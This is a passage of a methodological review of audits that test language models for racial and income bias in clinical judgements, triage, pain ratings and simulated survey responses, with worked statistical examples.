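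The conclusion depends on how well the margin is chosen. For pain ratings, Young and Matthews used one point on the scale from 0 to 10, which is half the change that patients with chronic pain consider important. They concede that this is generous for a test of bias, because the two-point figure describes changes within one patient, not differences between groups. In their larger study, they also report results for margins of half a point and a quarter of a point. The people who decide which differences would be faults should also set the margin when they make that decision.

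### When outputs number in the millions

In a very large audit, almost any gap is statistically significant. With 100 independent answers per group and rates near 50%, a gap has to reach about 14 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. With a million answers per group, 0.14 points is enough. The p-value then mostly reflects the number of answers, so the size of the gap matters more.

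*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own workings, had this problem with more than 11,000 paired trials. It reported the smallest margin the data supported, instead of choosing a margin and reporting a pass or fail. An auditor of group differences can do the same by adding 1.645 standard errors to the size of the gap. For a gap of 0.2 points measured on a million answers per group, the result is about 0.3 points, and readers can judge whether a gap of that size would matter.

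Whether a gap is large enough to matter depends on how the output is used. A gap of 0.2 percentage points in simulated support for a vaccine is far smaller than the sampling error of a typical survey. But if a triage system assesses five million patients from each of two groups every year, a gap of the same size in urgent referral rates means 10,000 fewer urgent referrals a year for one group.

Millions of outputs may also provide much less evidence than they seem to. Tonneau and colleagues compared demographic cues using 14.8 million prompts, but all of them came from 501 user questions. A test that treated every prompt as independent would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence about other questions.

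## What audits of clinical judgements have found

Audits have reached different conclusions about whether a patient's race changes a language model's clinical judgement. Some found a shift in almost every model tested, while others found no effect distinguishable from chance. Fewer audits have tested the effect of poverty, but their results are more consistent. When a prompt describes the patient as poor, homeless or uninsured, at least one of the model's recommendations usually changes.

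### Early findings on race

In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions based on misconceptions about race, and repeated each question five times. All four models gave some answers that relied on discredited ideas about racial differences, though their answers to the same question varied. In 2024, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 real cases, and the models predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. Young and Matthews, who review both studies, think the findings depend partly on the models' age.

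*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) describes an older care-management algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs because it relied on predicted costs. If hospitals have spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, a model can predict costs accurately and still be unfair, because Black patients' lower costs understate how ill they are.

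GPT-4 did not show racial disparities in every task. Cameron Young and colleagues, a separate group from Young and Matthews, rewrote 40 real pain cases for every combination of race and sex and gave the resulting 480 versions to GPT-4 and Gemini. Neither race nor sex affected the models' pain ratings or their choice and dose of opioid. But the study did not estimate how small a difference it could have detected, so it may have missed a modest disparity.

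### Income and medical scans

The largest audit, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, tested income as well as race. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six from each model for every version of a case.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended advanced scans, such as CT or MRI, more often for high-income patients, and more often advised low-income patients to have no further tests. Some models also recommended mental health evaluations because of patients' demographics rather than their symptoms. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou adds that models more often directed patients labelled as Black or homeless to urgent care or invasive procedures.

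The result for scans is hard to defend because a low income doesn't change which scan a patient needs, and the label alone doesn't show that the patient can't get one. But the comparison doesn't show which group received worse advice. The models may have ordered unnecessary scans for rich patients, withheld useful ones from poor patients, or both. The number of outputs also doesn't measure the size of the gap, and Mount Sinai describes the changes in the models' decisions as occasional.

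### Poverty and mental health referrals

A smaller audit, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), measured one of these effects using 100 cases of patients with bowel symptoms. An OpenAI model wrote the cases, and two senior specialists checked them. Each case had one version without a demographic label and 33 versions with one. Ten models answered four questions about every version, giving 136,000 answers in total. The questions were whether the bowel disorder was functional, whether the patient needed more tests, whether the patient needed an endoscopy, and whether to refer the patient for mental health care.

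The clearest differences were in mental health referrals. Compared with unlabelled patients, the odds of a referral (the chance of a referral divided by the chance of no referral) were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients, 1.48 times as high for unemployed patients and 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients. With an odds ratio of 1.49, models that referred 20% of unlabelled patients would refer 27% of low-income patients, and models that referred 50% would refer 60%.

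Homeless patients of every race had significantly higher odds of a mental health referral, which suggests that housing mattered more than race. Some of these referrals may be defensible, since poverty and unemployment put people under strain. But the symptoms were the same, and a referral can lead doctors to treat a physical complaint as a psychological one.

The analysis compares labelled patients with patients who had no label, so it does not directly measure the gap between rich and poor. It also pools the ten models, and Levartovsky and colleagues did not examine how the models differed. A strong effect in two models could therefore produce the same odds ratio as a weak effect in all ten. Two of the researchers, Omar and Klang, also worked on the Mount Sinai audit and on *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), which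 used 100 invented cases of dizziness. These audits share much of their method, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Insurance and referrals in Chinese models

A study of Chinese models found the biggest gap between insured and uninsured patients. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care by Chinese large language models*, tested Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan on 19 cases from a medical teaching collection. They used two values each for sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and wrote every combination into each case, making 32 versions. They ran each version 25 times on each model, for a total of 45,600 answers.

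The models recommended transfer to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often for uninsured patients than for insured ones. The gap was 1.1 points for ethnic minorities compared with the Han majority, and 0.8 points, or eight more recommended transfers per thousand patients, for people with low incomes compared with those with high incomes. All three gaps were statistically significant, but not equally convincing. The insurance gap was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, although most of it came from Qwen, while the ethnic gap showed no consistent pattern across cases.

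Liu and colleagues interpret the transfers as a refusal to treat. They suggest that the models reflect a health system in which hospitals try to avoid patients who may not be able to pay. Referring an uninsured patient somewhere cheaper could be good advice, but not if the transfer only protects the first hospital's finances.

The same study found no significant differences in advanced imaging by income or any other attribute, which contradicts the Mount Sinai result. The two studies differed in their models, cases and health systems, so the income gap in scans may not extend beyond the models and cases in the Mount Sinai study.

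The position of the correct diagnosis in the models' lists changed significantly with the patient's ethnicity in seven of the 19 cases and with income in five. But no group consistently got worse diagnoses, so an average across cases would hide most of these changes. On a separate set of eight cases, the models rated minority, low-income and uninsured patients as having less healthy relationships, for no obvious medical reason.

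### The pain audit

The most careful test of race is the pain audit by Young and Matthews. In its first part, four small open-weight models assessed six emergency cases, with the patient's race and sex either stated or suggested by a name. Every group's average pain rating was within 0.12 points of White men's on a 0-to-10 scale. Rates of strong opioid recommendations differed by at most 10 percentage points when the prompt stated race and 6.7 points when it gave a name. None of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

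When given only names, Google's Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but most of the difference came from one name. The audit used two White male names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Other patients' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An audit with Greg Baker as its only White man would have suggested that Gemma favours women and minorities. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them, and the researchers did not test them formally.

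The second part of the audit added the 50 clinician-written cases from Q-Pain, because six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. It covered 24 configurations of 17 models. A configuration is one model at one setting for reasoning, which is the text that some models write before they answer. Seventeen of the configurations answered the Q-Pain cases. The analysis included 58,080 answers and 1,386 comparisons with White men.

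Only 25 of the comparisons had a p-value below 5%, and none survived a correction across the whole study. With a separate correction within each configuration, six survived. All six came from Q-Pain prompts that stated race, and all six favoured Black patients, in the sense of a higher pain rating or more opioids:

| Configuration | Patients | Difference from White men |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Black men | Pain rated 0.147 points higher |
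| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black men | Pain rated 0.150 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black men | Opioid offered 10.3 percentage points more often |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black women | Opioid offered 10.0 percentage points more often |
| gpt-oss 120B, low reasoning effort | Black women | Pain rated 0.160 points higher |
| Beam 501B, reasoning on | Black women | Pain rated 0.173 points higher |

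These six results come from three models, so they count as far fewer than six independent findings. A difference of 0.17 points in a pain rating is too small to matter to a patient. A difference of ten percentage points in how often a model offers an opioid could matter, but it appeared in only one configuration.

There is strong evidence that race makes no important difference to pain ratings. Equivalence tests showed that all 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases were smaller than half a point, and 237 were smaller than a quarter of a point. However, Llama 3.2 gave each of the six emergency cases one fixed rating regardless of the patient, so its ratings of those cases could not have revealed a disparity.

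The evidence on opioids is weaker, and the six emergency cases could not rule out even large differences. On Q-Pain, 229 of the 238 differences in opioid offers were demonstrably smaller than ten points, but only 170 were demonstrably smaller than five. Nine of the 17 configurations also offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time. These configurations could still offer opioids to other patients less often, but a slight bias against those patients would rarely change the answer. Because an opioid is the right answer in all 50 cases, they cannot show whether a model gives one group unnecessary opioids.

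The choice of model affected opioid dose recommendations far more than the patient's race did. Gemma 3 recommended the higher dose for White men in 6% of its answers, and Llama 3.2 did so in 93%. Gemma 3 also chose the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often when Young and Matthews used it through an online service than when they ran a compressed copy on their own computer. The two setups differed in several ways, so Young and Matthews cannot say which difference was responsible. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an audit of one copy of a model applies to another.

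### Triage and what happened to the patients

Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas used a design that can show whether a change in a model's judgement was a mistake. Using real emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, they paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, where only one later deteriorated. Three open models had to choose which patient in each pair to prioritise. All three picked the higher-risk patient at rates well above chance when the records contained only neutral clinical facts, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026).

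The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate. If the model switched to the other patient, they counted the switch as harmful. In *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, Alexander (2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Calling the patient a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Young and Matthews report that homelessness, age and substance use also caused harm. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

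This is better evidence of error than a difference between two invented patients, but the experiment adds the label only to patients who got worse. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients, a model that gave them lower priority would be right on average, yet the experiment would record only its mistakes.

Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral with stigmatising descriptions, and the stigmatising ones did more harm in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the paired descriptions differed in substance as well as tone. In an example from UT Southwestern, one patient has "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and the other had injected heroin that day, a difference that would also change how a doctor treated them.

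Another triage audit did find an effect of race. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) examines teams of models in which each model gives an answer, then the team discusses the case and agrees on a decision. The researchers gave 120 real emergency cases to 20 teams, built from five open-weight models and four ways of organising the discussion. Each case had five versions, which described the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or did not state a race. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) reports that adding the word "Black" made the team's decision more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and did not change it in the other three.

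The 60 runs are not independent results, because they used the same cases and the same five models. The count shows that the shift was consistent in direction, but not that it was large. The comparison in that account is also with a patient whose race the prompt did not mention, so some of the shift could come from mentioning race at all. A comparison between Black and White patients would reveal this.

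The two triage audits could both be right, because Jarrett and colleagues counted a change as harmful only if it lowered the priority of the patient who later deteriorated. If the word "Black" makes models treat a case as more urgent, adding it to that patient's record would not cause a harmful switch. An increase in urgency would also match the small shifts towards Black patients in the pain audit. The racial effect may also depend on sex. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found gaps between combinations of race and sex in emergency triage.

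More urgent treatment is not necessarily better treatment. It could bring unnecessary tests, and in a crowded emergency department it makes somebody else wait.

### Why the results differ

The audits probably disagree partly because some cases leave more room for judgement than others. On the Q-Pain cases, the clinical facts accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in each model's pain ratings, leaving little that race could explain. Levartovsky and colleagues found the most frequent differences in whether models referred people with bowel symptoms for mental health care, which is much more a matter of opinion. Salinas and colleagues found a similar pattern outside medicine, where gaps between names mostly disappeared when the prompt included a relevant number.

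Akhras and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions about palliative care that were designed to provoke bias, and experts judged a third of its answers to be biased. This result is better evidence of how a model can fail than of how often it does in ordinary use. Researchers have also begun to audit less structured judgements, such as nursing care in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases* (2025) and the causes of a child's obesity in *Same child, different risk* (2026).

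Newer models may also be less biased. The best evidence comes from Q-Pain, which researchers have used to test several generations of models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups differently on these cases, and the models in the pain audit mostly did not. Young and Matthews suggest that training models to be assistants has removed the most direct form of this bias, and perhaps made them more cautious when a prompt mentions race. They did not test either idea. They also required short, fixed-format answers, and a model might show more bias when it writes freely.

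Results also depend on whether race is stated or only implied by a name. Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no difference in triage ratings between Black and White names, whereas the teams in *Disparity Laundering* were given the word "Black" and responded to it. Models often fail to infer race from a name, so a null result with names is weaker evidence of fairness than a null result with stated race.

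Some reported effects may be mostly random variation. *Beyond Accuracy* found that adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. The least stable model that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested changed its decisions even more often when it received an identical clinical prompt again. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but the 20.3% could be largely bias or largely chance. Young and Matthews point out that audits rarely report how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. They also cite two reviews, of 38 and 92 studies, that describe bias in clinical models as pervasive. That conclusion depends on the underlying studies, many of which did not check for this variation.

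The real patients in these audits are less varied than the number of studies suggests. Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, supplied all the cases in *Disparity Laundering*, some of those in the Dallas audit, and the 40 pain cases that Cameron Young's group gave to GPT-4 and Gemini. The way this hospital keeps records could therefore affect several results.

### How the evidence on income compares with that on race

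Researchers have tested race more rigorously than income and, as the review by Omar and colleagues showed, far more often. For one narrow task, rating pain from a short case, there is now good evidence that race has almost no effect on the ratings given by the models tested. Nobody has produced comparable evidence for income, and Young and Matthews list insurance status among the things their audit left out.

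The audits of poverty find effects more regularly, but they measure different things:

| Signal of poverty | Effect on the model's advice | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | Fewer advanced scans than for high-income patients | Mount Sinai |
| Low income | 1.49 times the odds of a mental health referral | Levartovsky and colleagues |
| Low income | 0.8 points more transfers, no difference in scans | Liu and colleagues |
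| No insurance | 4.5 points more transfers | Liu and colleagues |
| Insurance status | No consistent harm to triage priority | Jarrett and colleagues |
| Homelessness | Harmful changes in triage priority | Jarrett and colleagues |
| Public housing | More emergency room recommendations | Wong |

A patient described as poor might get fewer scans, more mental health referrals and a quicker trip to the emergency room, so these findings don't show a single bias against the poor. Homelessness has some of the largest effects, but it can justify a change of plan. Stated income is the cleaner test, and the evidence for its effect is limited to a gap in scans that one audit found and another did not, a moderate increase in mental health referrals, and a very small increase in transfers.

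Calling a patient "low-income" in the prompt may itself cause part of the effect. People rarely mention income in a medical case unless it matters, so a model could treat the label as a reason to change the plan. An auditor could test this by listing every patient's income as a routine entry, next to age and sex. Liu and colleagues described patients only as low- or high-income, so their results cannot show whether the models' advice changes gradually with income or only for the very poor.

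### Which models remain untested

None of these audits tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 models. The Mount Sinai and gastroenterology audits date from the first half of 2025, and both triage audits on real emergency cases tested only open models. The pain audit collected its answers in November 2026, but the models it tested from these three companies were smaller or older, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

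These results may not carry over to the strongest models, which reason at length before they answer. In the pain audit, turning on reasoning made DeepSeek offer opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. Cost is not much of an obstacle to testing the strongest models. Young and Matthews paid $2.98 for 3,120 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, so the same audit of a model fifty times as expensive would cost about $150.

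## What audits of simulated survey respondents have found

Simulated surveys are easier to check than most clinical judgements because real people have often answered the same questions. On familiar political questions, models can come close to the overall result. They are much less accurate for individual groups, and two audits found especially large errors for Black respondents. Audits have produced conflicting results on whether models exaggerate or understate differences between groups, probably because the same model can do both.

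### From a profile to a group estimate

To simulate a survey, a researcher prompts a model with each profile, the question and its answer options, then averages the answers within each group, weighting each type of profile by its share of the real population. Each step can change the gap between groups. If a profile contains only a few facts, the model has to fill in the rest, and it can treat a group's tendency as true of every member. The answer options can instead hide a gap. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favoured options labelled "A", and answered almost at random when the researchers shuffled the options. Both patterns would produce much the same result for every group.

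The way researchers read a model's answers can also change the gap between groups. Keeping only the most probable answer can exaggerate a gap or erase it. If the model gives yes a probability of 80% for group A and 60% for group B, the researcher records a yes for everyone. To keep the percentages, the researcher can read the probabilities of the answer tokens or ask the model what share of the group would give each answer. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often these two methods disagree about a group's most likely answer. If the token probabilities of yes are 55% for group A and 50% for group B, but the model's stated percentages are 45% and 50%, the choice of method reverses the gap.

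### The early case for simulated samples

Early optimism about silicon sampling had a real basis. Argyle and colleagues turned each election survey participant's race, gender, age, party and other details into a first-person backstory, then had GPT-3 answer as that person, for example by predicting their presidential vote or listing words to describe a political group. Simply asking GPT-3 what Americans think would have reproduced whatever its training text over-represented.

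Argyle and colleagues looked for a property they called algorithmic fidelity. They tested it by comparing simulated and real answers within subgroups, such as people of one race or one party, as Li, Li and Qiu (2025) explain in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. This external comparison is more demanding than checking the overall average. But party and ideology predict a person's vote very well, so votes are among the easier answers to simulate from a profile that includes both. Shor and colleagues add that the good results may partly reflect memorised text, since models may have seen material about these surveys in training.

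Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT simulate participants in the same election survey and rate their feelings towards various groups. The average ratings were remarkably close to those of real people, but individual ratings varied too little. Regression estimates, which measure the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant, often differed from those in the human data, and some had the opposite sign. A study of race that relied on the simulated answers could therefore have reported a gap in the wrong direction, even though the overall average looked right.

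According to Shor and colleagues, the simulation also got worse when the profiles left out party and ideology, and its results changed as the model was updated. Yet they note that later researchers have generally cited the paper as an example of how well models reproduce overall opinion.

### Errors for racial groups

Pew modelled its digital twins on members of its own survey panel, so it had high-quality human data to check them against. Smith reports that, in the results Pew published in September 2026, the twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults, exaggerated differences between demographic groups, and made some answers look nearly universal.

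Pew has an interest in the outcome, because its reputation depends on interviewing people. Two days before the results came out, Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Pew's interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and Pew is unusually well placed to run the test.

The survey company Verasight, which also sells surveys of real people, reached similar conclusions in 2025 using simpler profiles. Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT* reports an average error of 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model, and an average error of 8 points for demographic subgroups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports an average subgroup error of 10 points, with errors of up to 30 points for the smallest subgroups, although overall results on frequently asked political questions were within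 4 points.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that AI estimates of Black and Hispanic respondents' opinions were off by about 15 points on average. In one case, GPT-4o mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of President Trump by 15 points, according to Futurism. A campaign using that figure would think it had far fewer Black voters to persuade or lose than it did.

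Some of the largest errors may come from the human survey rather than the model. If only 25 people in a subgroup answered a question and opinion is evenly split, the human percentage has a standard error of 10 points. Chance could therefore explain part of a 30-point error in a tiny subgroup. It is much less likely to explain an average error of 15 points in groups as large as Black and Hispanic Americans, unless the survey included very few of them.

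### Comparison with the survey average

A simulation of a group should at least predict the group's answers more accurately than the overall survey average does. A model can fail this test even if it gets the direction of every gap right. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another, equally large group support a policy. The survey average is 50%, which is wrong by 5 points for each group. A model that gives 35% and 65% correctly identifies the more supportive group but is wrong by 10 points for both. The average is therefore a better estimate of each group's support, although it shows no gap between them.

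*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures the value of an estimate for a group by the number of real group members a researcher would have to survey to get an equally good one. On 36 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, using the overall result as the estimate for each of 20 demographic and political groups was worth surveying 36 members of each group. For Democrats, Republicans and independents in a set of newer polls, the overall result was worth only 11 members, presumably because opinion differs more between parties than between most demographic groups.

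A model does not need to be very accurate to match samples this small. When opinion is evenly split, the standard error is about 8 points for a sample of 36 people and about 15 points for a sample of 11. A model that misses subgroup opinion by 8 to 10 points on average, as in Verasight's tests, may therefore add little to the overall result, although those tests used different questions and groups.

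The model may still be useful if a researcher already has the overall result from real people. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* also tests estimates that use the model only for the gap between a group and the whole population. Suppose the model gives 70% for the whole population and 60% for one group, but a real survey gives 50% overall. The researcher subtracts the model's 10-point gap from the real result and estimates 40% for the group. This removes any error that affects everyone equally, but it doesn't correct a gap that the model exaggerates. The General Social Survey answers date from before the models were built, so memorised results could make a simulation look more accurate than it would on a new question.

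### Do the subgroup answers add up?

If a model represents a population accurately, its answers should be right for Black adults, for low-income Black adults and for every narrower group. Li and colleagues call this structural consistency. A model can be right about a broad group but wrong about its subgroups, because their errors can cancel out.

In a hypothetical survey about a tax on sugary drinks, 60% of people in one racial group have low incomes and 40% have high incomes.

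1. The auditor asks the model about the group without mentioning income. The model gives 40% support for the tax.
2. The auditor asks about low-income and high-income members separately. The model gives 60% and 30%.
3. The auditor combines these two answers in proportion to the group's real make-up: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%. This is 8 points higher than the answer for the group as a whole.
4. The auditor compares all the figures with the answers of real people.

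| | Model | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income members | 60% | 40% |
| High-income members | 30% | 60% |
| Whole group, combined from the two rows above | 48% | 48% |
| Whole group, asked directly | 40% | 48% |

The combined figure matches the survey exactly, but the model's estimates are 20 points too high for low-income members and 30 points too low for high-income members, which reverses the income gap. An auditor who checked only the combined figure would conclude that the simulation worked.

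The first three steps need population shares, which a census can supply, but no survey answers. Some contradictions are visible even without the shares. If the model had given 25% for the whole group, for example, no mixture of 60% and 30% could have produced it. A smaller mismatch may not be a contradiction, because a prompt that doesn't mention income may lead the model to assume a different mix of incomes from the real one. The fourth step needs human data and is the only one that tests accuracy, since a model that gave 10% for every group would pass the first three.

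Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on two questions from the 2020 American National Election Study, about abortion law and policy towards unauthorised immigrants. They found significant inconsistencies between levels of aggregation, and far too few people with minority opinions in the simulated groups. Both questions are unusually divisive, and the researchers acknowledge that developers' restrictions on controversial subjects can affect the answers. The results may therefore be worse than for an ordinary health question. The models are also now old.

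To explain the missing minority opinions, Li and colleagues suggest that models are optimised to give the likeliest answer. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, and the model answers "support" with probability q. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen member is:

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q is 1, so the best strategy is to answer "support" every time. The simulated group is then unanimous, even though 40% of the real group disagrees.

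The mathematics is right, but it doesn't describe the first stage of a language model's training, when developers score the model on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that followed. Its average score on this question would be 0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.6, the true share. The explanation better fits the later training on human preferences, or researchers' practice of keeping only the most probable answer. If the later training is the cause, GPT-3 may have reproduced the variety of opinion better than the chatbots that replaced it.

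### Rare combinations and the order of facts

Supporters of synthetic respondents often suggest using them for groups that are hard to survey. Shor and colleagues tested this idea by having 18 models predict individuals' views on a wide range of policies and comparing the predictions with answers from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a survey of Americans' political opinions. The models did better than random guessing, and the large commercial models generally did best, but accuracy fell substantially for less common groups such as Black Republicans.

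The models relied heavily on the person's party, with much less evidence that they made accurate use of other characteristics. This can distort a racial gap even if the model ignores race completely. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B are Democrats, and everyone else is a Republican. In reality, 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, whatever their race. The model exaggerates the party difference and gives 90% and 10%:

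| | Real people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% |
| Group B | 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46% | 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42% |
| Gap | 16 points | 32 points |

The racial gap doubles, even though changing the race on any profile would not change the model's answer. If Black and White Republicans actually disagreed about the policy, the model would not reproduce that disagreement. The simulation would then overstate the racial gap overall and understate it within each party.

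An overall average is unlikely to reveal an error about a rare group. If Black Republicans make up 1% of a sample, a 30-point error for them changes the overall result by only 0.3 points. Simulations are also hardest to check for the groups they are supposed to help with, because few real members are available for comparison.

Shor and colleagues also reordered the facts about each person in the prompt, without changing the facts or their wording. This alone could shift the overall estimate by ten percentage points or more, which is larger than many racial gaps. Researchers should use the same order for every group, but this may not be enough, because a new order could affect one group more than another. It is safer to repeat the survey with several orders and report how much the gap changes.

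In January 2026, Shor and colleagues wrote that they had not seen enough improvement across models to suggest that these problems would disappear with further development. Developers have since released much stronger models.

### Why models exaggerate some gaps and flatten others

Some of the dispute comes from confusing variation within groups with differences between them. Li and colleagues use "homogeneous" to mean that members of the same group agree too much, which is compatible with Pew's finding that the groups are too far apart. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treat flattening and caricature as risks of the same method.

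A model that overstates majorities can widen some gaps between groups and narrow others. For example, it might turn 45% support into 35%, 55% into 65%, 70% into 93% and 80% into 98%. If real support is 55% in one group and 45% in another, the simulated gap is 30 points instead of 10. If real support is 80% and 70%, the simulated gap is only 5 points. This model would appear to exaggerate group differences in a survey where most questions divide the groups, and to flatten them in one where most people agree.

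According to Li and colleagues, Boelaert and colleagues found in 2025 that models' answers varied much less between groups than people's did. Wang, Shan and Ku also found that models made groups too similar. In the vaccination study, models mostly understated racial gaps too. These results contradict Pew's unless the topics, profiles or models explain the difference.

Whether a model widens or narrows the gaps between groups probably depends partly on the topic. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites a test on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, in which the models' bias varied by topic. Party strongly predicts opinion on partisan issues, so a model that relies on it will tend to widen gaps between groups that vote differently. On a question with no obvious party line, the model has less information to tell groups apart and may produce similar answers for everyone.

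But unfamiliar questions sometimes produce exaggeration instead of flattening. When Verasight asked about limiting local zoning rules so that more homes could be built, the model put the wrong side in the lead and exaggerated support for both sides, partly because almost none of its synthetic respondents said "don't know". *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that models also often overestimate how much an experimental treatment, such as reading a persuasive message, changes people's answers.

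There is only weak evidence that giving a model more personal information makes it depend less on stereotypes. Pew's twins had detailed profiles and still exaggerated differences. Extra facts may not help if the model keeps relying on one strong cue, such as party, and they can strengthen a stereotype if several of them point towards the same group. Another approach is to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on real people's survey answers. *Probable but Not Valid* cites studies in which this brought simulated answers closer to those of real groups, but Verasight still had problems when it tried the method.

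The same answers can also look good or bad depending on the measure. Suppose again that 60% of a group supports a policy. A model that answers "support" for everyone agrees with 60% of the real individuals, but it puts support at 100%. A model that answers "support" at random 60% of the time matches the group's level of support, but it agrees with only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of individuals. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that, in practice, a prompt that improves agreement with individuals can make the distribution of answers less accurate.

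An auditor can check whether a model exaggerates or flattens a gap by dividing the simulated gap by the real one, keeping the signs. If 60% of group A and 50% of group B really support a policy, a simulation that gives 70% and 50% doubles the gap, for a ratio of 2. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the model flattens the gap, and a negative ratio means it reverses the gap. The ratio is unreliable when the real gap is close to zero, so the auditor should also report both gaps in percentage points. The auditor should also report each question separately, because exaggerated and flattened gaps can cancel out in an average.

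## What audits of generated patients, records and advice have found

Auditors of model-written patient records and advice count who appears in the text, average the symptom scores or measure how the text reads, because there is no single answer to compare between groups. They have found large distortions in the mix of patients that models invent, and a large gap in simulated depression scores between income groups. The evidence conflicts on whether the language of medical advice differs between groups. Adding a patient's race and gender to a clinical note can change the facts a model extracts from it.

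### Measures for text and populations

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of generated patients from each group | Who appears in the records | How the text portrays them |
| Average symptom score by group | Which groups the model makes more ill | Which symptoms occur, and how much patients vary |
| Share of variation explained by demographics | How much the scores depend on the profile | Which group scores higher, and whether it should |
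| Readability | How long the words and sentences are | Whether the advice is right |
| Sentiment | How positive the wording is | What the text recommends |
| Length | How much text each group gets | Whether the extra text is useful |

To measure each race's share of generated patients, an auditor needs a rule for identifying race from the text. In *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a study of invented characters, the extraction program records race only if the text states it, and must not infer it from a name, neighbourhood or food. This keeps the auditor's own stereotypes out of the data, but it leaves out every character whose race is only implied.

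Suppose one model gives low-income patients an average score of 10 and high-income patients 6, while another gives 9 and 5. Income explains 94% of the variation among these four averages, and the choice of model explains the other 6%. If the second model gave 6 and 10 instead, income would explain none of the variation, because the two models' four-point income gaps would run in opposite directions and cancel out.

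The usual readability score is Flesch reading ease, on which higher scores mean easier text:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

Text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 65 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale. "Take two tablets" and "Take ten tablets" get the same score, so a readability audit would miss the dangerous difference in dose. It would also miss the unsupported assumptions about patients that *Beyond Accuracy* warns about.

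### Which patients models invent

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4 to write teaching cases for 18 conditions. For each condition, they ran ten prompts 100 times each, producing 1,000 patients. They then compared each demographic group's share of these patients with published American figures.

GPT-4 exaggerated real differences in who gets a disease. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but GPT-4 made the patient Black in 966 of 1,000 cases and a Black woman in 810. It generally produced too few Hispanic and Asian patients, except for stereotyped conditions such as hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it produced too many.

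Instructions did little to correct the skewed demographics of the patients GPT-4 generated. Telling it to consider how common the disease is in each group barely changed each group's share of the patients. Telling it to avoid bias made it produce too many women and Black patients for every disease, compared with the real figures.

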